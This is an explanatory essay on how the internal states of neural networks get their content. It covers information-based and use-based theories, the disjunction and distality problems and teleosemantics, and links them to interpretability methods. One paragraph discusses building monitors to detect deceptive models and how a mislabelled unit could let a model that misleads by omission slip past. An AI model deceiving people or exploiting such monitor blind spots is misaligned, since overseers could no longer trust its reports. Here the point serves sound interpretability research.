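# How the internal states of AI systems get their content: information-based and use-based theories, and how interpretability methods test them

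## What it means for a state inside an AI system to represent something

Psychosemantics is the study of what internal states mean and what makes them mean it. Philosophers first asked these questions about minds. A person who believes that the sun is bright is in some physical state, presumably a brain state, and philosophers wanted to know which physical facts make that state about the sun. The same question now comes up for neural networks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network by its inner workings, often report that some part of a model represents a city, a piece on a game board or the truth of a sentence. Whether such a report is right depends on what it takes for part of a model to represent anything.

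In a hypothetical network that accepts both pictures and text, one unit (a single number computed afresh for each input) goes up when the input concerns cats. It goes up for photographs of cats, a paragraph about a neighbour's tabby and the French word "chat", and stays near zero for bridges and tax law. These responses are not enough to justify labelling the unit "cats". Photographs of cats are also photographs of fur, and most texts about cats contain the word "cat" or a translation of it, so the unit has also gone up for fur and for the word on nearly the same occasions. The unit may also represent nothing, and its changes may be a by-product of other computation, as a laptop's warmth is a by-product of its work.

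Further tests can rule out some candidates for what a unit represents. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes sensitivity from specificity. A unit is sensitive to cats if its activation rises when cats are present, and specific to cats if it reaches its highest values only then. An engineer can therefore test the unit on a hairless cat and a fur coat. If its activation rises for the cat and stays low for the coat, fur is a poor candidate. The paper also includes a sceptic's objection that any system that learns to predict data well will end up with internal variables that correlate with variables in the process that produced the data, because efficient compression requires it. We should therefore expect to find a good correlate of cats whether or not the unit is about cats, and no amount of such testing can answer this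 objection.

### Vehicle, content and error

Philosophers call the thing that represents the vehicle, and what it represents the content. Here the vehicle is the unit, and the content, if the engineer is right, is cats. Machine learning researchers use the word "feature" for both, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, defines an "activation feature" as a number extracted from a network's activity, which makes it a vehicle. Other writers say that a model has learned the feature *positive sentiment*, which is a content. It is safer to use "feature" only for the property represented, and not for the unit that represents it. A researcher can be right about which contents a model represents but wrong about which of its parts carry them, or the reverse.

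Some contents are objects or categories, like cats. Others are propositions, like *there is a cat in this picture*. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and unlike an object or a category, it is true or false. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, gives the example of the proposition that the sun is bright. A belief, a hope, an English sentence and its French translation can all share this proposition as their content.

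A state misrepresents when it represents something as being so and it isn't. Suppose the cat unit's activation rises in response to a blurred photograph of a fox at dusk. The network has made a mistake if the rise means that a cat is present, but not if it means that a small furry animal is present. Every number in the network is the same on both readings, so something else must determine whether the network has made a mistake.

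Ryder illustrates misrepresentation with an alcohol thermometer. If the glass has a small hole and some alcohol leaks out, the column can stand at the 10-degree mark when the temperature is 12 degrees. We would all say that the reading is wrong, even though the height of the column follows lawfully from the temperature and the hole. A theory of content has to allow for such errors.

### The thin sense of "representation" and the explanatory one

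Most uses of "representation" in machine learning don't require any of this. A deep network transforms its input layer by layer, and practitioners call each layer's pattern of activity a representation of the input. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes this as the least restrictive of three levels at which people use the word. At this level, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

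The thin sense is useful for a lot of engineering. It lets people ask whether a layer keeps all the information a task needs and discards the rest, without first settling a philosophical dispute. But it can't help with the cat unit, because it doesn't account for misrepresentation and doesn't pick out one thing that a state represents. Baker and colleagues illustrate both problems with examples from vision. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will at first reach left for an object on the right. The natural explanation is that their visual system misrepresents where things are. But flipping an image destroys no information, so in the thin sense their visual states are as good as anyone's. The second example is a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. Its activity correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and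 a bit of surface texture, so in the thin sense it represents all three. By the same reasoning, the cat unit represents cats, fur and the word "cat", so the thin sense doesn't give the engineer the single label she wanted.

Cognitive scientists usually require more of a representation, because they use the term to explain behaviour. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, takes up the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that almost any causal step between a network's input and its output now counts as a representation, which leaves the term empty. On Yetman's account, a representation is a stand-in that a system uses to deal with the thing it stands for. His example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink the printing works had in stock. A walker uses the map to get around the streets, but not to do anything involving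 the ink, so for the walker it represents the streets and not the ink.

Baker and colleagues describe a third sense, between these two, in which the information must be useful to the system and in a format the system could use. Signals leaving the retina already contain the information about which object is in view, but it is so tangled that they need a lot of processing before a simple readout can recover it. Baker and colleagues decline to rank the three senses because they think each suits different research. That seems right as a point about vocabulary, but it doesn't help someone who has switched from one sense to another without noticing.

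In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) think that this has happened with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues (2024), who proposed the hypothesis, measured how similar pairs of inputs were in one model's internal states and compared the results with those for the same inputs in another model. Larger and better models agreed more, even when one worked on images and the other on text, and Huh and colleagues suggested that the models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that the measurement concerns representation in the thin sense, since two models can arrange their inputs alike without anything determining what either arrangement is about. They also cite a follow-up by Gröger and colleagues (2026), who showed that chance correlations increase as models grow. Correcting for this removed much of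 the agreement, though some local agreement remained.

### What a theory of content has to explain

Labeling the unit "cats" specifies what it represents but doesn't explain why it represents that. Philosophers of language similarly distinguish a semantic theory, which assigns meanings to expressions, from a metasemantic theory, which states the facts because of which expressions have those meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) illustrates the distinction with an anthropologist studying table manners, who might record a community's rules or ask what about the community puts those rules in force rather than others.

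The distinction also applies to internal states. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that represents edges. The claim that it represents edges is part of semantics, and the claim that it does so because of its causal connections with edges is part of metasemantics. The word "psychosemantics" comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who used it as the title of a 1987 book and again in the title of a 1990 essay, *Psychosemantics, or, where do truth conditions come from?* The essay's subtitle is the metasemantic question, which is the focus of most of the literature. Chalmers remarks that "psychometasemantics" would be the accurate name for this work, but the word is a mouthful.

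Engineers who label units can hardly avoid making assumptions about metasemantics, the question of what gives a state its content, though they seldom intend to. If a unit's activation rises on a thousand cat photographs, that is evidence for the label "cats" only if rising in response to cats has something to do with representing them.

An explanation of how a state gets its content must not rely on content that already exists. We can explain why a thermometer represents 10 degrees by pointing to the people who read it that way, and a red octagon at a junction means "stop" by convention among drivers. Both get their content from minds. If those minds got their content from other minds in turn, the explanation would never end, so most theorists look for states whose content does not depend on a reader. (Ryder notes that interpretivists, who think content depends on how one would best interpret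 a system, may not accept this.) On this requirement, the engineer's label can't be what makes the cat unit represent cats. Whether the label is correct has to depend on something in the network, its history or its surroundings.

Chalmers sorts the candidate principles for what makes a state represent something into two groups. Information principles are based on a state's causes. They hold that a state represents X when it correlates with X under the relevant conditions, such as those in which the species evolved or the network was trained. Use principles are based on a state's effects, so that a state represents X, roughly, when it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X.

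Information-based and use-based theories each have a counterpart in interpretability research. A researcher who shows a network thousands of inputs and records which ones raise a unit's activation is following an information principle. One who raises the unit's activation directly and finds that the network starts producing text about cats is following a use principle.

The cat unit can satisfy one principle and fail the other. Suppose it tracks cats perfectly but no later part of the network uses it. It then represents cats according to a simple information principle, but nothing according to a use principle. Or suppose it sits near the output and its only effect is to make the word "cat" more likely to come next. Its activation would then rise for "let the ... out of the bag", where no animal is involved. Someone who only increased its activation and read the resulting text could easily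 conclude that it represents cats, when it more plausibly represents the word.

According to Chalmers, few people think that either information-based or use-based principles are enough alone. Information-based principles work well for perception but less well for abstract matters such as addition or democracy, which are hard to treat as something upstream that an internal state correlates with. Use-based principles handle abstract matters better, but they often allow several possible contents that the system's behaviour does not distinguish. More and more theories therefore appeal to both. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding's proposal for neural networks does too, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases it as adding a third criterion, misrepresentation.

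### Inside a transformer

Most of these systems are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, "Colosseum" takes up four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models (*PatchLens*, 2026). The model gives each token a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation vector, and it commonly has thousands of entries.

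Each layer adds to the vector and leaves what was there in place. If $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ at some position, then in outline

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell .$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the contribution of attention, the mechanism that brings in information from other positions in the text, and $m_\ell$ is the contribution of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. These contributions add to a running total at each position, called the residual stream, which every component reads from and writes to.

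A vector with $d$ entries can be treated as a point in $d$-dimensional space or as a direction in that space. How far an activation vector $h$ extends along a direction $v$ of length 1 is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ give 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Much interpretability work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes as the claim that an activation vector is a sum of vectors, one for each concept that it encodes. On that assumption, the vehicle for cats need not be a single neuron. Early work on image models looked for single neurons, but Williams and colleagues report that many researchers now expect to find features spread across many neurons, as directions almost at right angles to one another. The puzzle about the vehicle's content is the same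 whether the vehicle is a neuron or a direction.

An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation to see what changes downstream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists three kinds: steering, ablation and patching. Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activation $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$. With the numbers above and $\alpha = 2$, the vector moves to (4.2, 5.6) and its extent along $v$ rises from 5 to 7. Ablation removes a component's contribution, and patching replaces an activation with one from a different run of the model. All three rely on the running total. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that anything added at one layer is carried to every later layer, where other components can respond to it.

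*PatchLens* divides interpretability techniques into observational ones, which read activations and show what a model represents, and interventional ones, which alter activations and show what it uses. This is a useful description of laboratory practice, but it also assumes an information-based theory of content, probably unintentionally. If reading activations is enough to show what a model represents, then representing something is a matter of carrying information about it, which use theorists will deny.

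### Where a wrong label leads

Other labels, such as "deception", matter more in practice. Williams and colleagues describe the hope that researchers will catch deceptive models by monitoring their internal states. Suppose a team finds a unit that is more active on transcripts where an assistant lies, and labels it "deception". If every lie in the transcripts was also a false statement, the unit may represent falsehood instead. A monitor built on it would then flag honest mistakes and miss a model that misled someone by leaving things out, which Williams and colleagues count as deception without lying. More transcripts of the same sort would make the team more confident without showing which label is right. If the team instead increased the unit's activation and the model began to say false things, the unit might represent deception, but it might also just make the model less accurate. The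 team could record every activation correctly and still choose the wrong label by misinterpreting what the recordings show.

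## Theories that derive content from information

A fuel gauge carries information about the petrol in the tank whether or not the driver looks at it. Information-based theories start from connections like this one and try to explain how thoughts, and perhaps activations, get their content from them. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the best-known theory of this kind in a 1981 book. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, states its central definition. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ when

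$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1 .$$

Here $k$ is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. If a chess player knows that her opponent's knight is on one of two squares, then when she learns that it is not on the first, she also learns that it is on the second. Gauges and units in a network have no prior knowledge, so $k$ drops out for them. The second condition excludes anything that was already certain before the signal.

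On Dretske's account, a signal carries information about something only if the connection between them is lawful. If your phone happened to ring whenever mine did, someone who knew this could use it to make predictions, but your phone would still carry no information about who was calling me. Similarly, if a photographer happened to put a sofa in every cat picture and in no others, a unit that responded to the cats would activate whenever there was a sofa, without carrying information about sofas.

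Dretske gives several reasons for the strict requirement that the probability be 1. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that an animal is a cat (at 0.91) and that it is asleep (at 0.91) but not that it is a sleeping cat, because the probability of both may be as low as 0.82. Information could also be lost along a chain of copies even if every link met the threshold. And information would lose its connection with knowledge, since a ball drawn from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones has a 0.94 probability of being red, but the person who draws it doesn't yet know that it is red. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought the requirement was a mistake, but not one that was fatal to Dretske's general plan.

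### The cat unit in numbers

Many writers now use a weaker notion, mutual information, which comes in degrees. Yetman defines it as

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) .$$

$H(X)$ is the entropy of $X$, the average surprise in finding out its value. It equals $-\sum p \log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability of each possible value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die about 2.6 bits. $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average entropy of $X$ that remains for someone who knows $Y$.

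Suppose the engineer from the previous section runs 1,000 inputs through her network. Of these, 200 show cats, 100 show foxes and 700 show neither. She counts the cat unit as firing when its activation exceeds a threshold, and finds it fires on 190 of the cats, 60 of the foxes and nothing else.

Before she looks at the unit, her uncertainty about whether an input shows a cat is

$$H(\text{cat}) = -0.2\log_2 0.2 - 0.8\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}.$$

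Among the 250 inputs on which the unit fires, 76% show cats, which leaves 0.80 bits of uncertainty. Among the 750 on which it does not fire, only 10 show cats, which leaves 0.10 bits. The weighted average is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.10, or about 0.28 bits, so the unit carries about 0.45 bits of information on whether an input shows a cat.

She can do the same for "cat or fox". The starting uncertainty is 0.88 bits, because 300 of the 1,000 inputs show a cat or a fox. When the unit fires, no uncertainty is left, since every such input shows one or the other. When it is silent, 50 of the 750 inputs do, which leaves 0.35 bits. The remaining uncertainty averages about 0.27 bits across all inputs, so the unit carries about 0.62 bits about "cat or fox".

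She had to choose the properties before she could measure anything. Dretske makes a related complaint about the mathematical theory of communication, which is that one can average how much information a set of messages carries but not what the messages are about. (With real activation vectors, which have thousands of entries, researchers can't count cases like this, so they use the errors of a trained classifier to put a lower bound on the information.)

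### The disjunction problem

By either measure, "cat or fox" is the better candidate for what the unit represents. On Dretske's definition, the unit's firing carries information about "cat or fox" but not about "cat", because the probability of a cat, given firing, is only 0.76. But if the unit represents "cat or fox", then its firing was correct for all 60 foxes, whereas the engineer wanted to say that it misrepresented them as cats.

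This is the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor made famous in a 1984 paper. It arises for any theory on which a state represents whatever reliably causes it. *Covariance II*, a discussion of Fodor's work, notes that some things that aren't cats cause the mental symbol for cats, and that some cats don't cause it. The engineer's unit has both difficulties, since it responded to 60 foxes and missed 10 cats.

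The problem is especially serious under Dretske's definition, which does not count false information as information. The unit can carry the information that a cat is present only if a cat is present. If the unit represented whatever it carried information about, it could never misrepresent.

Some candidates score higher than "cat or fox". Suppose the 190 cats on which the unit fires were the well-lit ones and the 60 foxes were the ones photographed at dusk. Then "well-lit cat or fox at dusk" holds for exactly the inputs on which the unit fires. It scores 0.81 bits, which is the entropy of the unit itself and so the highest score any candidate could get. A search for the content with the most information will therefore always end at a content on which the unit makes no errors. Ryder makes the same point about the thermometer with a hole in it. Strictly, the height of its column carries the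 information that *either* the glass is intact and it is 10 degrees, *or* the glass has a hole of a certain size and it is 10.5 degrees, and so on for everything else that could go wrong.

Relaxing the requirement of certainty doesn't help much. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention a version that only requires a state to raise the probability of what it carries information about. But the unit's firing also raises the probability of a fox, from 0.10 to 0.24. A threshold of 0.75 would count "cat" as content and exclude "fox", but it would also count "cat or fox". The only reason to choose 0.75 is that we already know which answer we want. Ryder adds that no single threshold could suit everything, since people are much better at judging, for example, temperature than whether someone is angry.

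A more promising idea is to reverse the probability and ask how likely the unit is to fire given each candidate. This probability is 0.95 for cats, 0.60 for foxes and 0.83 for "cat or fox", which favors "cat". But it is 1 for well-lit cats, so the method would select "well-lit cat" instead. Ryder calls this the problem of ideal epistemic conditions. A state tends to correlate best with its object seen under good conditions, but we don't think the state represents those conditions.

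A thought can also have a cause that it isn't about without being a mistake. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. No dog is there, but the person hasn't mistaken the question for one. This is the usual case for a language model, because a riddle whose answer is "a cat" may make the unit fire just as a description of a cat would.

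### Which inputs count

All of these figures depend on the mixture of inputs the engineer used. In the table below, only the mixture changes. The unit still fires on 95% of cats, 60% of foxes and nothing else.

| Inputs, per 1,000 | Probability of a cat, given firing | Bits about "cat" | Bits about "fox" | Bits about "cat or fox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set: 200 cats, 100 foxes | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
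| Cat owners' app: 200 cats, no foxes | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Wildlife camera: 20 cats, 280 foxes | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

In the app, the unit's firing guarantees a cat, and "cat" and "cat or fox" can't be told apart because they are true of the same inputs. With the wildlife camera, the unit carries far more information about foxes than about cats. If the information a unit carries about its current inputs determined its content, moving the computer into a wood could change what the unit represents.

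A theory of this kind therefore has to specify which inputs are relevant. According to Chalmers, teleological theories rely on correlations in the environment where a system evolved or learned, while informational theories rely more on those in its current environment. For a neural network, the choice is between the training data and the inputs it receives in deployment. A test set is a poor compromise between the two. Test data set aside from the original data will give roughly the same figures as the training data. If the engineer instead assembles a new set of cats and bridges, the unit will fire only for cats, because the set contains no foxes.

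Dretske accepts that some choice of this sort is unavoidable. A voltmeter carries information about a voltage only if we treat certain things as fixed, such as the stiffness of its spring. He calls these the channel conditions, and gives variations in them a probability of zero. He also admits that what we treat as fixed is partly a pragmatic matter. This seems acceptable for a voltmeter, whose makers know what it is for, but it is a bigger problem for a unit that nobody designed, because the choice of conditions determines what the unit represents.

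### Learning and normal conditions

Dretske allows for error by separating the period in which a state acquires its content from the period in which the system uses it. A child learns what a bird is from examples and corrections, until something in her head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same type of state occurs. The state still represents a bird, because it developed to carry that information, so she has made a mistake. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarize the view, a state represents what it carried information about at the end of the learning period.

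This can be applied to a network, since a network has a training period. In the best case, the cat unit fires on foxes early in training, but training gradually removes these responses until it fires only on cats. It then represents cats, and if it fires on a fox after deployment, that is a mistake. But networks are usually still making errors when training stops. If the unit is still firing on 60 foxes in every 100 at that point, it carries the information "cat or fox", and that is what it represents from then on. It may also be unclear when learning ended, because developers commonly train a language model on a large body of text and then train it again to behave as an assistant, and the second round can change what a unit responds to.

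Suppose instead that the training data contained no foxes. Ryder describes a similar case with Monarch and Viceroy butterflies, which look alike. On the philosopher Jesse Prinz's version of the view, a concept that someone acquired from Monarchs alone represents Monarchs, because only they caused her to acquire it. On Dretske's version, what could have caused her to acquire it also matters, and a Viceroy would have done so just as well. Likewise, a fox would have activated the cat unit if the network had been shown one.

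Dretske's reply to another objection makes this problem worse. All water contains oxygen, so why has a child who learns to recognize water not learned to recognize oxygen? He answers that we can test her on rust and air, which contain oxygen but aren't water, and she won't respond. This is a good test, but it uses examples from outside her lessons to find out what she learned in them. If we test the cat unit on foxes in the same way, we find that it learned to respond to something that cats and foxes share. The same goes for the child and the aeroplane. It is hard to see why her failure to respond to rust should count as evidence about what she learned, while her response to the aeroplane shows only that she makes mistakes.

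A related repair appeals to normal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces it to Dennis Stampe, who in 1977 discussed cases like tree rings. Twelve rings mean twelve years of growth only if the weather has been normal, since a tree may not add a ring in a very bad year. Similarly, the cat unit may represent whatever makes it fire in good light, at a reasonable distance and with nothing in the way. The only foxes that set it off in the engineer's data were photographed at dusk, so under normal conditions it fires only for cats.

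We still need a reason to count good light as normal. The engineer's network will also have to deal with the night sky, and a unit for stars works properly only in the dark. Ryder objects that we seem to need to know what a state represents before we can say which conditions are normal for it. If so, those conditions can't explain why it represents what it does. Calling the whole training distribution normal would avoid this circularity, but the problem of the foxes at dusk would return.

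Fodor also objected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, that even if the unit represents cats in good light, the theory doesn't explain why it should represent the same thing in bad light. Its response to the fox at dusk is an error only if it still represents cats in bad light. This weakness matters because deployed networks often run in conditions that were rare or absent in training.

### Asymmetric dependence

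Fodor's own solution, published in 1987 and refined in 1990, relies on how one causal connection depends on another, rather than on a special period or special conditions. In Ryder's example, pencils cause the mental symbol "pencil" because of how they look, and a carrot sometimes causes it too, but only because carrots can look like pencils. If pencils didn't cause the symbol, carrots wouldn't either, but pencils would still cause it if carrots stopped looking like them. The carrot connection depends on the pencil connection and not the other way round, so the symbol represents pencils, and applying it to a carrot is a mistake. Lancaster University's *Fodor*, a set of notes on the 1990 version, uses his term "robustness" for the fact that a symbol can keep its meaning when other things cause it, which the theory has to explain.

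For the cat unit, Fodor's claim would be that foxes make it fire only because cats do. An engineer can test this in a network, though not in a brain. She could retrain the network until foxes no longer make the unit fire, then check whether cats still do. They probably would. She could also retrain the original network until cats no longer make the unit fire, but there are many ways to do that. If the retraining removed the unit's response to pointed ears and fur, foxes would stop making it fire too, as Fodor's theory requires. If the retraining kept that response and suppressed the unit only when there was some sign of a cat in particular, foxes would still make it fire. The result depends on which change she makes, and so on the retraining data. Fodor would need a reason for treating one of these changes as the relevant one that doesn't assume the unit represents cats.

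Causes that bypass the senses are another difficulty. A blow to the head might make someone think of a pencil, and this wouldn't depend on pencils causing the thought. Fodor replied that his theory gives only a sufficient condition for content, so it doesn't apply to such a symbol. Ryder reports the worry that if all our symbols have some strange cause of this kind, the theory could apply to none of them. Every unit in a neural network has such a cause, because anyone with access to the activations can set them directly. Setting the cat unit to a high value this way would work just as well if cats had never affected it.

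None of these repairs has won general agreement. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* recounts a conversation with three philosophers who treated it as accepted wisdom that nobody had solved the disjunction problem, though the post's author thought the theories had made important progress. Many theorists now add that a state represents what evolution or learning selected it to indicate, so its content depends on its function as well as the information it carries.

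### Which link in the chain

Solving the disjunction problem would rule out foxes, but there would still be a chain of causes between a cat and the unit. The cat reflects light into a camera, the camera produces a grid of pixel values, and the network's early layers turn these into activations that set off the unit. A theory must therefore also explain why the unit represents the cat rather than the pixels. Philosophers call this the distality or distance problem. Ryder's example is a fuel gauge, which responds to the level of petrol only by responding to the current in a wire.

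The later links have an advantage because a network's activations are a fixed function of its input. Some set of pixel grids makes the unit fire, so when it fires, the probability that the input belongs to this set is 1. The unit is a less reliable sign that the input shows a cat. In the engineer's data, it carries 0.81 bits about whether the input belongs to the set and 0.45 bits about whether it shows a cat.

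Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, prove a more general result. Let $X$ be the presence of a cat, $C$ a later link such as the pattern of pixels, and $B$ the firing of the unit. Suppose that each link makes the next more likely and that the cat affects the unit only through $C$. Then

$$P(B \mid X) - P(B) = \frac{P(C \mid X) - P(C)}{1 - P(C)} \, \bigl[ P(B \mid C) - P(B) \bigr] .$$

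The fraction is less than 1 unless cats always produce $C$. So $C$ raises the probability of firing by more than a cat does, no matter how reliable the camera is.

They then tested eight theories that use only causes and probabilities, two of which were equivalent, along with 240 combinations of them. To pass, a theory only had to give the right answer for at least one set of probabilities. Some could handle the disjunction problem and some the distance problem, but none could handle both. Choosing the candidate that makes the unit most likely to fire handles disjunction but fails on distance because of the inequality above. Choosing the candidate that is most probable when the unit fires can handle distance, since any one pattern of pixels may be very unlikely even when a cat is very likely. But it fails on disjunction, because "cat or fox" is always at least as probable as "cat". A version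 based on mutual information also fails on distance.

Roche and Sober did find one formula that passes both tests, which compares squares of probabilities. They don't propose it as a serious theory, and it fails when both alternatives make the state more likely, as cats and foxes do here. They take their results as a reason to look further, since there are many other formulas to try. But the results also give some support to theories that use more than probabilities.

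Fodor answered the distance problem by arguing that almost any pattern of stimulation can make someone think of a tuba, including a report in any language they understand. He held that tubas can take part in a law of nature, but an open-ended list of such patterns can't. This argument has some force for the cat unit, which responds to photographs, English text and the French word "chat". If the unit responded only to a certain arrangement of edges, the case that it represents pixels would be much stronger. But a network accepts inputs of limited size, built from a fixed set of values, so the list of patterns is finite, though far too long to write out. For a model that reads only text, the chain may also stop at the word "cat" and not reach cats.

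### Edges, addition and democracy

Information-based theories work best for perception, as in Chalmers's example of a neuron that represents edges. Only some images contain edges, edges affect the neuron through a fairly stable process, and an experimenter can present them one at a time. The problems above remain, but there are fewer candidates for what the neuron represents.

Addition is much harder for these theories to explain. It was certain that 2 + 2 = 4 before any signal arrived, so this fact fails the second condition of Dretske's definition, and nothing can carry information about it. Mutual information gives the same result, because something that never varies has zero entropy. A unit could carry information about the sum of two numbers in a prompt, because that sum does vary. But if no number in the training data is larger than a million, the unit carries just as much information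 about the output of a function that matches addition for numbers up to a million and differs for larger ones. If we think the network represents addition, this must be because of how it works out its answers.

Democracy varies from place to place, but it has no characteristic look, and people write about it most where they lack it or fear losing it. A unit that fires on text about democracy may correlate better with the word, or with reports of elections, than with democracy itself. Unicorns are a harder case, because they don't exist and so nothing can correlate with them. Dretske suggested that we build such concepts out of simpler ones, like horses and horns, but Ryder considers this unpromising because philosophers have had little success breaking concepts down into simpler parts.

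Some contents differ even though no measure of information can distinguish them. Every equilateral triangle is equiangular and vice versa, so a unit that carries 0.6 bits about whether a triangle is equilateral also carries 0.6 bits about whether it is equiangular, whatever the inputs. Yet a student can believe that a triangle is equilateral without realizing that its angles are equal. Ryder reports that theorists usually distinguish such contents by their different roles in a person's thinking, such as which conclusions she draws from each.

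## How training may fix content, and whether text-trained models reach the world

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. The usual explanation is that hearts exist today because past hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood, while the thumping contributed nothing. Teleosemantic theories explain content in the same way. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), these theories share the view that an internal representation carries information about the world, has the function of carrying it, and guides the system's behaviour because it carries it. For example, natural selection favoured certain neurons in the visual cortex because they responded to edges. When they fire for an edge that isn't there, they malfunction and so misrepresent. This happens in the Kanizsa illusion, where people see the outline of a triangle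 that nobody has drawn.

Appealing to functions explains how the cat unit can be wrong. Suppose the engineer trained her network to name the animal in a picture, and the unit still fired for 60 of every 100 foxes when training stopped. On Dretske's theory, it then represented "cat or fox". A teleosemanticist asks which of the unit's responses explain why the network has it. Training strengthened the response to cats because it led to correct answers, and weakened the response to foxes, without removing it, because it led to wrong ones. On this view, the network has the unit because of its response to cats, so firing for a fox is an error.

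### Producers, consumers and tasks

Teleosemanticists disagree about which part of this history fixes the content. Their standard example is a frog that snaps at flies. Cells in its visual system fire when something small and dark moves past, and they respond just as readily to a pellet as to a fly.

In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Karen Neander argues that a perceptual state represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to. The frog's cells respond to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value. On this view, the state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and it is accurate even when the thing going by is an inedible pellet. Her theory stays close to information-based theories, but uses function to determine which information counts. She also addresses the distance problem by arguing that the visual system responds to patterns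 of light as a means of responding to objects, and not the other way round, so the state represents the object.

Ruth Millikan holds that a state's content depends on its consumers, the parts of the frog that use it, such as the tongue and stomach. The state represents whatever condition had to hold for those parts to do their job on the occasions that explain why frogs still have this mechanism. Snapping fed the frog only when there was food to catch, so the state represents food and is false when the pellet triggers it. This account is much closer to a use theory, and it doesn't require the state to correlate well with what it represents. In Millikan's example, a beaver's tail-splash can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms, because the few accurate ones explain why beavers splash.

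Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory with a example of imaginary creatures called kimus. A mutation gives them a state that is caused by red things and makes them approach those things. Every dawn they climb a hill towards the red sky, and so avoid the predators that hunt in the valley below. Millikan's theory seems to imply that the state represents the absence of predators, although no kimu could recognize a predator.

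Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics, set out in a 2018 book, combines the two approaches. It starts from a task function, an outcome that a system achieves in a range of circumstances and that evolution or learning has stabilized because of its consequences. The theorist then asks how the system achieves that outcome. If part of the explanation is that an internal state correlates with something relevant to the task, and that later processing exploits the correlation, the state represents that thing. A system can also represent something by exploiting an internal arrangement that mirrors an arrangement in the world, as a map does.

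These differences affect the cat unit if the training pictures contained no foxes. On Neander's theory it probably represents pointed ears and fur, since those are what it learned to respond to, and it is accurate when a fox appears. On Millikan's theory it represents cats, because the answer that later layers gave was correct only when there was a cat. Shea's theory would also favour cats, since the correlation with cats explains the network's success more directly than the correlation with ears does. (Neander intended her theory only for perception, so she might have had nothing to say about a unit in a language model.)

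### Whether gradient descent is selection

Natural selection needs a population whose members reproduce at different rates. A neural network usually learns by gradient descent, which works on one network at a time. After each batch of examples, it changes every weight $w$, one of the numbers that set the strengths of the network's connections, by

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} .$$

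Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the output was, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. The derivative is how fast the loss would rise if the weight increased, so each step moves the weight in the direction that reduces the loss.

Nothing reproduces here, but teleosemanticists have long accepted that learning can confer functions too. What they need is for a feature to persist because of what it does. For a weight that feeds into the cat unit, whose activation is $h$, the derivative has two factors:

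$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \cdot \frac{\partial h}{\partial w} .$$

The factor $\partial L / \partial h$ depends on how the rest of the network uses the unit, and $\partial h / \partial w$ depends on the input. Suppose the weight is 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and the weight passes on a feature that cats and foxes share. On a picture of a cat, more activation would have reduced the loss, so let the factors be −2 and 1. The weight then rises to 0.7. On a picture of a fox, more activation would have increased the loss, so let the factors be 2 and 1, which brings the weight back to 0.5. With twice as many cats as foxes, and errors of about this size, the weight will rise overall, and the unit will keep firing for foxes even though each picture of a fox lowered the weight.

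If no later part of the network uses the unit, $\partial L / \partial h$ is zero and the loss does not change the weight. A unit could therefore track cats perfectly by accident and have no function, because training never favoured it for tracking them. This supports treating gradient descent as selection, since that view distinguishes features that persist because they help from features that happen to be there. Biologists similarly distinguish the heart's pumping, which is its function, from the thumping sound it makes.

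Evolution preserved hearts because past hearts pumped blood, whereas gradient descent increases a weight because a slightly larger weight *would have* reduced the loss. A single step from random weights therefore looks more like design than selection. But training takes many thousands of steps, and a half-formed cat unit already contributes to correct answers. Later steps preserve it because removing it would increase the loss. That seems close enough to how learning stabilizes a habit in an animal.

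### What each stage of training selects for

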